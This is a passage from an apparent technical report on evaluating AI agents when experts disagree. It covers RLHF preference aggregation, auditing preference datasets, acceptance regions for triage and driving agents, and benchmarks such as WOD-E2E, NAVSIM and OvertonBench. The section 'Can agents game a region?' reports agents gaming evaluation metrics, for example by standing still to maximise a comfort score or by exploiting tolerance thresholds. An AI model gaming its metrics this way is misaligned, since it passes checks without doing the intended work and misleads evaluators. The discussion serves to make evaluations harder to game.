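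PLC-DPO and RW-DPO adjust each pair separately, relying less on a label when it conflicts with the predictions of the model being trained. Neither did worse as more labels were flipped, but this doesn't show that they identified the flipped labels. PLC-DPO's corrections involved flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet it did as well as RW-DPO, whose corrections targeted them more accurately. Both also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped. They may work mainly by making training less aggressive, or by correcting errors in the original labels. The judge was a reward model, so the win rates don't directly measure what people would prefer.

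*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports a better result for conservative DPO. When flips depended on the example, conservative and robust DPO both predicted preferences more accurately than plain DPO as flips increased. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a method can shrink the margins between scores and still be accurate. The two experiments also used different kinds of flips, so they don't show which correction is best in practice.

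### Two groups and a compromise

Random flips blur a shared preference, but annotators with different standards have no shared preference to recover. Suppose a user tells a health chatbot about chest pain, and four responses are available:

- X: go to the emergency department now.
- Y: rest at home.
- Z: see a doctor today, with a list of warning signs.
- W: see a doctor today, without the list.

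Half the annotators rank the four items X, Z, W, Y, and the other half rank them Y, Z, W, X. Everyone prefers Z to W, and every other comparison splits evenly. Given many comparisons of every pair, a Bradley-Terry model gives these scores.

| Response | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 67% | 0.53 |
| X | 50% | 0 |
| Y | 50% | 0 |
| W | 33% | −0.53 |

Z comes first, although nobody ranked it first. The fitted model also predicts that 63% of people prefer Z to X, when only half do. If all four responses start out equally likely, the trained chatbot chooses Z 87% of the time with *k* = 5 and 99% of the time with *k* = 10.

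Z is a reasonable choice if one chatbot has to serve everyone, because X or Y would give half the annotators their last choice, while Z gives everyone their second. Halpern and colleagues describe the winner under this kind of scoring as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. But rankings don't record how strongly annotators object. Suppose each annotator values their first choice at 10 and their last at 0. Z is an excellent compromise if they all value it at 9, since X and Y average only 5, but it serves everyone badly if they value it at 2. Both groups could have good reasons to value it that low, because a same-day appointment delays treatment for a heart attack and is unnecessary for a pulled muscle.

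Z's lead also depends on W being among the options. Without W, the other three tie. If the developer replaces W with a slightly worse version of X, X wins instead. Halpern and colleagues explain that this matters because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. The number of copies depends on how the developer sampled the responses and is weak evidence of what people want.

Pooled comparisons can't even show whether Z is anyone's favorite. If half the annotators ranked the responses X, Y, Z, W and the other half ranked them Z, W, Y, X, every pairwise percentage would be the same as before, but Z would be the first choice of half the annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices from a mixed group aren't enough to identify the underlying types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

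### Borda count and hidden context

The scoring in this example follows *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins against a randomly chosen alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses this way if comparisons cover all pairs equally, data are unlimited, and the model can give each response any score. Real reward models are more restricted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues that models whose scores are a weighted sum of a response's features can rank W above Z even when everyone prefers Z.

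Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't available to the reward model. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on everyone's choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which benefits most users slightly at a large loss to the students who need the grants.

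Bradley-Terry training still ranks responses by their average value to people if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. Hidden context can distort the ranking when some responses divide people and others don't, as in the chest pain example.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average satisfaction a training method can lose. They define *distortion* as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. Each person values responses between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley-Terry formula of their own, with a number β for how closely their choices follow their values. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

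(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time. The limit on distortion is then 2.5, so even the best method can end up with only 40% of the achievable satisfaction. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the limit, and it can grow exponentially with β when training must also keep the agent close to its starting point.

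A method called Nash learning reaches the limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. In the chest pain example, any mix of X, Y and Z qualifies, so Nash learning neither favors nor rejects Z. These are worst cases, and losses on real preferences can be much smaller.

### Do the annotators really hold different standards?

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the response pairs on which annotators disagreed to find out why. The most common reason was response length, a factor in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear requests were a factor in about a fifth, and errors in the responses in 14% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

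This is only moderate evidence, because the researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the text instead of asking the annotators. The same annotator might prefer the longer answer one day and the shorter one the next, and the resulting disagreement with another annotator would still look like a difference in taste.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied repeated judgments by the same person in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When someone scored nearly identical conversations in the PRISM dataset, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, people gave scores more than 30 points apart to 17% of pairs whose two items had the same meaning but different wording.

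Some disagreement between annotators therefore arises because individual annotators are inconsistent in their own judgments, but neither study measured both kinds of variation on the same pairs. Disagreement among three psychiatrists with clear and different clinical philosophies, like those in the Stanford study, needs a different remedy from disagreement among people who have no settled view about a greeting.

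### Keeping distributions or groups apart

An ordinary reward model gives a response a single score even when annotators disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues found that these models score one response above the other by about as much when annotators are divided as when they agree. An automated grader had the same problem, picking a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and 73% of the pairs they agreed on.

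*Distributional reward models* predict a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested them on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer to a trick prompt above a safe one, and how well it predicted which answers people found helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
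|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, near-worst score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model was safer only when the researchers judged each response by the low end of its range. Judging by the low end did not reduce accuracy on helpfulness, which was two points below the ordinary model's either way. But it penalizes any response that people disagree about. In the chest pain example, it would choose Z whether annotators valued it at 9 or at 2, because half of them value X at 0 and half value Y at 0.

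Distributional models also detect disagreement poorly. Given one pair of responses that annotators strongly disagreed about and one that they agreed on, the best models Zhang and colleagues trained picked out the disputed pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest using distributional models as a cheaper alternative to collecting several annotations per pair, but the accuracy seems too low for a safety test.

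*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the agent to help whichever group is worst off. The agent chooses Z if both groups value it at 9, but if they value it at 2, the agent mixes X and Y equally, which gives each group an average of 5. This method can therefore distinguish a good compromise from a bad one, but only if the groups' scores are comparable. Comparisons show how responses differ within a group, but not whether a score of 5 means the same to both groups.

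Another difficulty is that max-min training has the least preference data from the minority it is meant to protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that as the minority's share of the data fell, the method produced responses that the minority scored lower.

The agent can also give different groups different responses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one agent that considers a user's group memberships. They prove that it achieves the best possible worst-case distortion for every named group at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

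The developer has to name the groups before training and know which groups each user belongs to afterward. Smaller groups also require more data. For a group that makes up 5% of users, the same guarantee takes about 20 times as many comparisons as for the whole population. Coffee drinkers can each get the coffee they like, but in a medical test the groups are usually made up of doctors, while the user is a patient. Knowing that half the doctors prefer X doesn't show which patients should get X.

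### Auditing a preference dataset

An auditor should start with the individual labels, pseudonymous annotator IDs and the instructions the annotators received. Majority labels alone are not enough because they don't distinguish a 3–2 vote from a 5–0 vote. Some public datasets include several annotations per comparison. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

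The auditor also needs the pairs that the developers discarded. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of samples because annotators could not agree on them, and reported an alpha of 0.70. If that alpha covers only the remaining samples, it overstates how well people agree on the task. A reward model trained on the remaining samples would still have to score responses like the ones that were removed.

Preference labels can look like errors when annotators were following different instructions. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF that compared each pair with similar pairs and flagged 8,500 records, about 5% of the dataset. A language model confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these cases, which yielded 3,873 flawed records. Filters that examined each record alone missed over 99% of them, so comparing similar pairs is useful. But some of the flaws were cases in which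 annotators had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal, which an annotator told to choose the more helpful response might do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues check for mixed instructions by calculating what share of the variation in predicted scores comes from the responses themselves, and they attribute the rest to hidden context. The share from the responses was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for both together. An auditor who sees such a drop should keep the two sets apart or give the reward model the criterion for each pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing opposite preferences led its reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format, and that stating the criterion helped.

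Next, the auditor should have annotators repeat some pairs on another day, with the responses in the opposite order or the request slightly reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend these checks, and also recommend checking whether a person's answers to related questions are consistent. If the true reversal rate is 20%, repeating 200 pairs would estimate it to within about six percentage points. Comparing this rate with how often two annotators disagree shows how much of the disagreement could be occasion noise. The checks can't detect a person who consistently reads "helpful" as "reassuring", so the auditor should also ask a few annotators to explain their choices.

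Removing inconsistent annotators risks skewing the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this in PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on average. They may have read more carefully, but someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent, because their scores have little room to vary. The filter could therefore favor strict annotators over careful ones, so an auditor should report the results with and without it.

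Finally, qualified experts should relabel a random sample of pairs by the criterion that the agent's test will use. For the health chatbot, Doctors A, B and C could each rank responses X, Y, Z and W for 50 invented patients and mark those they consider unacceptable. The auditor can then compare the reward model's scores with each doctor's ranking. If the reward model puts Z first for a patient whom Doctor A would send to hospital and Doctor C would keep at home, the auditor can tell from the marks whether either doctor would accept Z.

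## Choosing between one reference behavior and an acceptance region

After experts have marked the behaviors they would accept, a validator still has to decide which combinations of marks count as a pass. For the patient with a 7% risk, Doctors A and B would choose "send" and Doctor C would choose "home". The table shows the results of applying seven possible rules to that patient, assuming each doctor accepts only their own choice.

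| Rule | Passes at 7% | Main error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's reference | That doctor's choice | Rejects other schools | One expert |
| Average of the experts | "Send" (average threshold 5.7%) | Can pass something nobody accepts | Several experts |
| Majority | "Send" | Rejects minority schools | Several experts |
| Anything any expert accepts | Both | Passes one expert's mistakes | Several experts |
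| Only what all experts accept | Neither | Rejects most disputed behavior | Several experts, and sometimes no way to pass |
| A region around each accepted behavior | Both | Depends on the width of the regions | Several experts, plus someone to set the widths |
| A verdict for each school | "Send" for A and B, "home" for C | Leaves the choice of school open | Enough experts in every school |

If the doctors gave response sets, Doctor C might also mark "send" as reasonable, and "send" would then pass even the strictest rule. Whether a rejection is false would still depend on whose standard is right.

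### Two drivers and an obstacle

Suppose a box one meter wide lies in the middle of an empty road. One driver passes it with the center of the car two meters to the left of the box's center, and another passes two meters to the right. Both cars are two meters wide, so a car's center has to stay more than 1.5 meters from the box's center to avoid hitting it.

The average of the two paths goes straight through the box. A test that scored agents by their distance from this average would give its best score to an agent that hit the box, and would score both drivers as two meters off. Behavior bounding would also pass the agent that hit the box, because that path falls within its range of two meters left to two meters right.

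Averages and ranges work for something like following distance. If one driver keeps two seconds behind the car in front and another keeps three, 2.5 seconds is fine. A validator who wants to use an average can first ask the experts whether they would accept it.

A majority vote avoids the crash, but if two drivers out of three go left, it fails every agent that goes right. Separate regions solve both problems. A test that accepts anything within 0.4 meters of either path passes drivers who go either way and leaves at least ten centimeters between car and box. With a tolerance of one meter, it would pass a car that hit half of the box. The tolerance should be smaller on the dangerous side, so someone has to look at each situation. If nobody on the panel braked and waited, an agent that did so would fail until someone added a region for it.

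### How the size of the panel changes the test

Adding experts makes an acceptance rule stricter if all of them must accept a behavior, and looser if one is enough. Suppose each expert independently accepts 90% of good behaviors and 10% of bad ones. With ten experts, the chance that all of them accept a particular good behavior is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The chance that at least one accepts a particular bad behavior is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

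| Rule | False rejection, 3 experts | False acceptance, 3 experts | False rejection, 10 experts | False acceptance, 10 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any expert accepts | 0.1% | 27.1% | under 0.1% | 65.1% |
| More than half accept | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| All accept | 27.1% | 0.1% | 65.1% | under 0.1% |

A validator who requires unanimity will therefore fail more good agents as the panel grows. If each of ten experts accepts a good behavior 90% of the time, all ten accept it about 35% of the time when they judge independently, and 90% of the time if they trained together and always answer alike. The figure for a real panel probably lies between the two.

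The best rule also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If one behavior in ten is bad, requiring a panel of three to accept unanimously does less harm on average than requiring a majority only when a false acceptance is more than 81 times as harmful as a false rejection. The ratio could be that high for a missed heart attack, but it is unlikely to be for a badly worded email.

The majority does so well in the table because the experts disagree only when some of them make mistakes. If instead 30% of the profession accepts a behavior for good reasons, a majority of a three-person panel will accept it 22% of the time, and a majority of a ten-person panel only 5% of the time. The larger panel's verdict is more predictable but no better justified.

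A quorum is a useful compromise. If a behavior passes when at least three of ten experts accept it, the false acceptance rate in the first example drops from 65% to 7%, with almost no false rejection. The behavior that 30% of the profession accepts would pass 62% of the time. The validator has to set the quorum before seeing the ratings.

### A policy that no doctor would follow

Suppose the triage agent sends a patient with a 3% risk to hospital and keeps one with a 9% risk at home. If the test accepts any decision that at least one doctor would make, both decisions pass, because Doctor A would send the first patient to hospital and Doctor C would keep the second at home. But no doctor who decides by risk alone would make both decisions, because the first implies a threshold of 3% or lower and the second implies a threshold above 9%.

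The number of such combinations grows quickly with the number of patients. Suppose there are ten patients with ten different risks between 2% and 10%. For each patient, each of the two actions is acceptable to at least one doctor on the panel, so a test that checks each decision separately passes all 1,024 possible combinations. Only 11 of these combinations can result from applying a single threshold to all ten patients, and only three match what Doctor A, B or C would do throughout.

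A validator should apply acceptance regions to an agent's whole policy, meaning its rule for acting across all situations, as well as to single decisions. Requiring the agent to match one doctor throughout would be too strict because it would fail an agent that consistently used a 7% threshold, which is no less defensible than the doctors' thresholds. Accepting any of the 11 threshold policies seems more reasonable.

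Real decisions are noisier, so a validator can count reversals instead. Ten patients form 45 pairs, and a reversal is a pair in which the agent sends the patient with the lower risk and keeps the other at home. An agent deciding by coin toss would produce about 11 reversals on average, while one applying a consistent threshold would produce none. The patients in a pair have to be alike in everything except risk, because otherwise there may be a good reason for the reversal, such as the patient at 9% refusing to go.

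A pattern of decisions can also matter when no two of them conflict. For example, when two triage levels were accepted, ChatGPT Health usually chose the less urgent one and lost no points for it. A test that scores each answer separately does not assess whether this tendency is acceptable.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure such tendencies. Each of its 4,335 tasks sets two values against each other and comes with two reference solutions, one for each value, which psychologists checked. A language model scores how closely the agent's actions match each solution, and the researchers combine the scores into a ranking of the agent's values. On one inventory of everyday values, privacy ranked last or second to last for all 14 language models tested. An agent could choose a defensible action in every task and still sacrifice privacy almost every time it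 conflicts with another value, which a hospital would want to know before giving the agent patient records.

### Waymo's score for several good paths

Waymo, the self-driving car company, uses separate acceptance regions in a benchmark for rare and difficult traffic situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each. The usual measure in this field is the average distance between the agent's planned path and the path the recorded car took, so passing an obstacle on the opposite side from the recorded car counts as a large error.

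For each rated scene, a model generates up to 64 five-second paths, and software narrows these down to a dozen or fewer. Raters choose three different paths, including at least one good one. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a major fault, such as an unsafe or illegal move, and 1 point for a minor one, such as needless braking. A path needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

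The agent's score against one rated path at one moment is

*s* × 0.1^max(*d* − 1, 0)

where *s* is the path's rating and *d* is the agent's distance from it as a multiple of the tolerance. The distance ahead or behind and the distance to the side have separate tolerances, and *d* is the larger of the two ratios. Three seconds into the plan, the tolerances are 4 meters lengthwise and 1 meter sideways. At five seconds they are 7.2 and 1.8 meters. These apply from about 40 km/h upward and shrink to half for a nearly stationary car. The benchmark takes the best score among the three rated paths, averages the results for three and five seconds, and raises any total below 4 to 4.

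Suppose an agent drives 1.5 meters to the side of a path rated 10 and far from the other two paths. At three seconds it exceeds the tolerance by 50% and scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. At five seconds it is within the tolerance and scores 10, so its overall score is the average, 6.6.

One of Waymo's examples closely resembles the case of the drivers and the box. The rated paths either stayed in the lane or changed lanes, and the agent drove fast through the space between them. It got the minimum score of 4, although it might have scored well against an average of the two maneuvers.

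But the formula would miss some collisions with the box. If both drivers were back in the middle of the lane after three seconds, a car that had driven through the box and ended up in the same place would get full marks. The formula also uses the same one-meter sideways tolerance that let a car hit half of the box. And because the best-matching path can differ between three seconds and five, an agent can get a high score for a mixture of two maneuvers, even though no rater assessed that mixture.

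Because the minimum score is 4, an agent that follows a path rated 0 gets the same score as one whose path is far from all three rated paths. Averaging across scenes can hide even more. As of October 2026, the best published average on the hidden test set was 8.135, which *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning* (2026) reports for a system built on Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 model. In principle, a system could reach that average by scoring 10 in 69% of scenes and 4 in the other 31%.

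Still, the score is a clear improvement on distance from a single recorded path. Xu and colleagues found that the two measures were only mildly related across 19 submitted systems, and one system was among the best on distance but well behind most others on the new score. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) also evaluates systems against several maneuvers.

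Waymo's three paths are alternative maneuvers that raters selected, not the choices of three experts with different standards. The benchmark therefore allows for different ways of driving well, but not for disagreement about what driving well means. If two raters would give the same path an 8 and a 4, someone has to choose one score before applying the formula.

### The competent and careful driver

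UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, sets a minimum level of performance instead of defining acceptance regions around recorded behavior. Where its specific rules don't apply, the system has to minimize risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

Its guidance includes a simple model of such a driver for situations like another car cutting in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, during which a car at 60 km/h travels about 19 meters. The driver then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. A collision counts as preventable if this driver would have avoided it.

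A minimum like this has an advantage over any region built from demonstrations, because an agent that reacts faster than every human driver still passes. The minimum also doesn't specify how the agent must avoid the collision. "Competent and careful" is deliberately more demanding than "average", since the average driver is sometimes tired or looking at a phone.

Disagreement returns when someone has to choose the numbers. If the model driver took a full second to start braking, the car would travel four meters further before it slowed, and some collisions classed as preventable would count as unpreventable. Drivers' reaction times differ mostly because their abilities differ, so a regulator can measure them and pick a demanding value. Doctors A, B and C are all competent and careful, so that standard doesn't help a regulator choose between their thresholds.

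### GitHub's essential steps

Software agents can also complete a task correctly in several ways. GitHub's *Validating agentic behavior when “correct” isn’t deterministic* presents a method for checking the company's Copilot cloud agent without a fixed script, and *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) explains the algorithm.

The algorithm starts with two to ten successful runs, each recorded as a sequence of screenshots. It merges screenshots that show the same state, using image comparison first and a language model for unclear cases. It then looks for states that every route to the end passes through, which compiler engineers call *dominators*. For example, if an agent has to open a code editor and search for some text, the editor's main window is essential, but a loading screen that appears in only some runs is optional.

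A new run passes if it contains the essential states in the right order and ends in the right final state. The agent may take any number of extra steps in between. The measure is

coverage = essential states reached / all essential states

and the usual requirement is 100%.

Sharma and colleagues built a model from three successful runs and tested it on 25 others, 14 of which had failed. It classified all 25 correctly. They report that the agent's assessment of its own success was 82.2% accurate, but that figure can't come from these 25 runs alone, since 20 correct answers would be 80% and 21 would be 84%. The main fault tested was a missing editor extension, which probably left obvious gaps in the screenshots. The method looks promising for finding such gaps, but the experiment was too small and simple to show how it handles subtler errors.

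Three runs are also a small sample for deciding which screens are essential. If a harmless screen appears in 70% of correct runs, there is a 34% chance that it appears in all three examples. The algorithm would then treat it as essential and reject the 30% of correct runs that lack it.

Allowing any extra steps creates the opposite risk, that bad behavior passes. An agent that deleted a file between two essential screens would pass as long as the final screen looked right. Adding a reference run that takes a different but equally good route weakens the test further. If the validator merged the two drivers' runs, the only essential states would be the road before the box and the road after it, so a car that drove through the box and kept going would pass.

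More successful runs can't fix this, because successful runs alone don't show what to reject. Sharma and colleagues suggest learning from failed runs as a future improvement. Until then, a validator could add a short list of forbidden steps by hand.

### Overton pluralism

Unlike a car, a chatbot that gives advice can present several views in one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls the set of all reasonable answers to a question the "Overton window", after the political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. A model has *Overton pluralism* if its response includes every answer in the window.

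Sorensen and colleagues also define two other kinds of pluralism. A model has *steerable pluralism* if it can faithfully follow a particular perspective on request, and *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as people in some population do.

The three kinds of pluralism would make the triage agent respond differently to the patient at 7%. With Overton pluralism, it would explain that some doctors would send the patient to hospital and others wouldn't. With steerable pluralism, it would apply whichever doctor's threshold the hospital had chosen, which fits a test with a separate verdict for each school. With distributional pluralism, it would randomly send two-thirds of such patients to hospital, matching the panel's votes. That could be useful for simulating doctors, but a real patient's treatment would depend on chance, and none of the three doctors would decide that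 way.

A model can also match a population's overall answers while making large errors about the groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups. In one group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swapped the groups would be wrong by 60 percentage points about each, but its overall figure of 50% would be correct.

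An agent that says only "rest at home" could stay inside the acceptance region without covering the window, because it leaves out the other view. An agent can also cover the whole window but leave the region, if it lists every reasonable view and adds a dangerous one. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want evidence that each view in a response has real support, as well as a measure of coverage. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance if the window is badly defined, and allow restrictions from above, for example for safety.

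#### Measuring the window

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a benchmark, OvertonBench. They recruited 1,208 people in the US and gave each of them three of 60 questions on politics and values. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the responses of eight language models represented their perspective. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. For one question,

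coverage = viewpoints the response represents / all viewpoints

and a model's score is its average coverage over all questions.

Participants held six viewpoints on a question about gun control. A response that represented only two of them would have a coverage of 0.33. If 61% of participants held one of those two views and 5% held the other, coverage weighted by group size would be 0.66. Weighting keeps rare opinions from having much effect on the score, but it also removes the protection that equal counting gives small groups. Choosing between the two versions is much like choosing between accepting what any expert accepts and following the majority.

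The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Taking the best response to each viewpoint from all eight models would reach only 0.69. On the weighted version, satisfying only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models.

These scores are less precise than they look. Each question had about 60 participants, so the score for a viewpoint with 5% support comes from about three people's ratings. The scores also depend on how the researchers combine ratings. They define a viewpoint as covered if most of its holders feel represented, but their calculation requires an average rating of at least 4. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most of them feel fully represented, yet the average is 3.4 and the viewpoint counts as not covered.

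Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with ratings of political slant and found that more pluralistic models tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, this is weak evidence of a trade-off, but pluralism and apparent neutrality are still different properties, because a bland answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's written answers into separate claims and checks how many of them a model covers. Coverage fell when the user revealed their own belief. A validator should therefore ask the health chatbot the same question about a pain as a worried user, as one who insists it's only a pulled muscle, and as one who gives no opinion.

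### Does a region excuse bad practice?

A wide acceptance region can make a common bad habit count as acceptable behavior. If most hospitals in an area still follow an outdated rule, an acceptance region that covers the full range of their doctors' decisions will include decisions based on that rule.

NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, shows how this can happen through a single exception. Its second version combines strict rules and softer goals, in a formula that *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) sets out:

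score = (product of the results for strict rules) × (weighted average of the other results)

A zero on a strict rule, such as the one against causing collisions, makes the whole score zero, however smoothly the car drove. This is a good way to combine fixed prohibitions with a wide acceptance region, because the agent can still choose among many paths.

However, if the human driver in the recording broke a rule, the agent gets full marks for that rule in that scene. The exception exists because drivers sometimes have a good reason to break a rule, such as leaving their lane when it is blocked. But it also excuses the agent for breaking the rule in ways unrelated to what the driver did.

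Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, measured the effect of this exception in a program that labels training data. The program labels 16,384 possible paths for each of 103,288 scenes. In 12% of the scenes, the human driver had broken at least one rule, so the program labeled all the paths as obeying every rule the driver had broken. In the typical scene where the exception applied to lane keeping, 88% of the paths had broken that rule before the exception was applied. The exception also canceled the traffic light rule in 2,156 scenes.

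Guo and colleagues briefly trained a driving model further, with and without the exception. Without it, the model's lane keeping was 2.5 to 3.5 points better in the affected scenes, but its plans changed more from one moment to the next, and neither version had a clearly better overall score. The exception clearly removes useful information from the labels, but the evidence that it worsens driving is mixed.

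A validator can avoid most of this by accepting the specific maneuver and leaving the rule in force. For example, letting the car cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle when the other lane is clear excuses far less than dropping the lane-keeping requirement for the whole scene. If nobody can say what would have been acceptable, leaving the scene unscored is better than passing every behavior.

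Prohibitions can also be too strict. Xu and colleagues object that the first version of NAVSIM's score heavily penalizes leaving the road, which a car may have to do in an emergency. Exceptions therefore need to be as carefully written as the prohibitions.

Inferring prohibitions from the panel is risky. Suppose the validator forbids only what all ten experts reject, and each expert independently recognizes 99% of dangerous behaviors. The validator would then forbid only about 90% of them, because a single expert's oversight lets a behavior through. For the triage agent, a responsible doctor should write down a few firm rules, such as never keeping a patient at home when the risk is 10% or more. The test can then accept either action when the risk is between 2% and 10%, as long as the agent's whole policy is consistent.

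The objection also applies to a single reference, since the expert who supplies it may have bad habits. A region at least shows that other experts do something else. But if outcome data show that a practice harms patients, the validator should exclude it no matter how many experts accept it.

### Can agents game a region?

An agent can learn to stay inside an acceptance region without doing what the region is meant to reward. Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, measures comfort using limits on acceleration and turning taken from human driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that this measure strongly favors standing still, because a stationary car never exceeds the limits. The apparent conflict between driving well and driving comfortably was no longer detectable once the measure was corrected to use distance traveled and models were compared at the same speed.

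Waymo's benchmark carries a similar risk. Two of the submitted systems used reinforcement learning. One used Waymo's score as its reward and scored 7.99, while the other used distance from the recorded path and scored 7.56. The systems also differed in their training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Xu and colleagues recommend rewards that match the evaluation, which makes sense if the score captures good driving. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that such training may overfit to a metric's thresholds. An agent could learn that being 0.9 meters to the side of a good path doesn't lower its score, even if there is a box in that spot.

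Developers can train toward a single reference in the same way, so narrowing the target doesn't by itself prevent the problem. It helps more to withhold some cases and experts from the developers, and to ask those experts about behaviors near the region's border. If an agent's decisions cluster just inside the region and the withheld experts reject many of them, the region is probably too wide. Each limit on bad behavior also needs a matching requirement to do something useful, as the parked car shows.

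### Who is responsible for the border?

If a patient dies after the agent kept them at home at 7%, the validator could say that Doctor C would have done the same. Doctor C could reply that they never approved the agent, and the hospital could point to the test. A single reference at least makes clear whose judgment the agent was supposed to follow.

Validators can solve part of this problem by recording, for each accepted behavior, which experts accepted it, which rejected it, and who decided that it had enough support. Experts should know whether they are being asked to describe their own practice or to approve an agent's, because a doctor might decide to keep a patient at home but not want a machine to make that decision.

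Evaluators could go further and report a separate verdict for each school, for example that the triage agent passes by Doctor C's standard and fails by Doctor A's. A hospital that wants to use the agent would then have to choose a standard, set the agent's threshold to match and have a named person sign the decision. This takes more work than publishing one pass mark, and small clinics may not have anyone qualified to choose. But the hospital knows how far away its patients live and how many its emergency department can take, which the panel did not know when it rated the cases.

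## Testing the agent against the panel and stating the result

A validator can use an acceptance region to judge each of the agent's actions. The validator can also compare the agent with the experts statistically, to test whether it could take an expert's place on the panel. Two such tests, one from research on language models and one from medical imaging, apply to systems that label cases. A triage agent's decision whether to send a patient can serve as its label.

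### Leaving out one expert at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a four-step method for deciding when a language model can replace human annotators.

1. Leave out one expert. For each case, calculate what share of the remaining experts agree with the agent, and what share agree with the expert left out.
2. Calculate ρ(agent), the share of cases in which the agent does at least as well as that expert, and ρ(expert), the share in which the expert does at least as well as the agent. Ties count for both.
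3. Test whether ρ(expert) − ρ(agent) is below a margin ε.
4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The agent passes overall if it passes against at least half of the experts.

The test needs at least three experts and usually 50 to 100 cases. The margin ε allows for the cost and effort of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. These values make sense for someone who wants cheaper labels, but the test is then most lenient on the tasks that need experts.

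Suppose Doctors A, B and C each decide whether 100 patients should go to hospital or stay at home, and they agree on 80. Of the other 20, Doctor A alone would send 12 to hospital, and Doctor C alone would keep eight at home. The agent contradicts all three doctors on six of the 80 undisputed patients. On the disputed ones, it sides with the majority for nine of the 12 and six of the eight.

| Doctor left out | Agent does better | Doctor does better | Tied | ρ(expert) − ρ(agent) | 95% upper limit |
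|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 85 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 94 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 88 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

All three upper limits are well below 0.2, so the agent passes against every doctor. However, the test counts errors without distinguishing between types. In all six errors, the agent could have kept a patient with a 15% risk at home.

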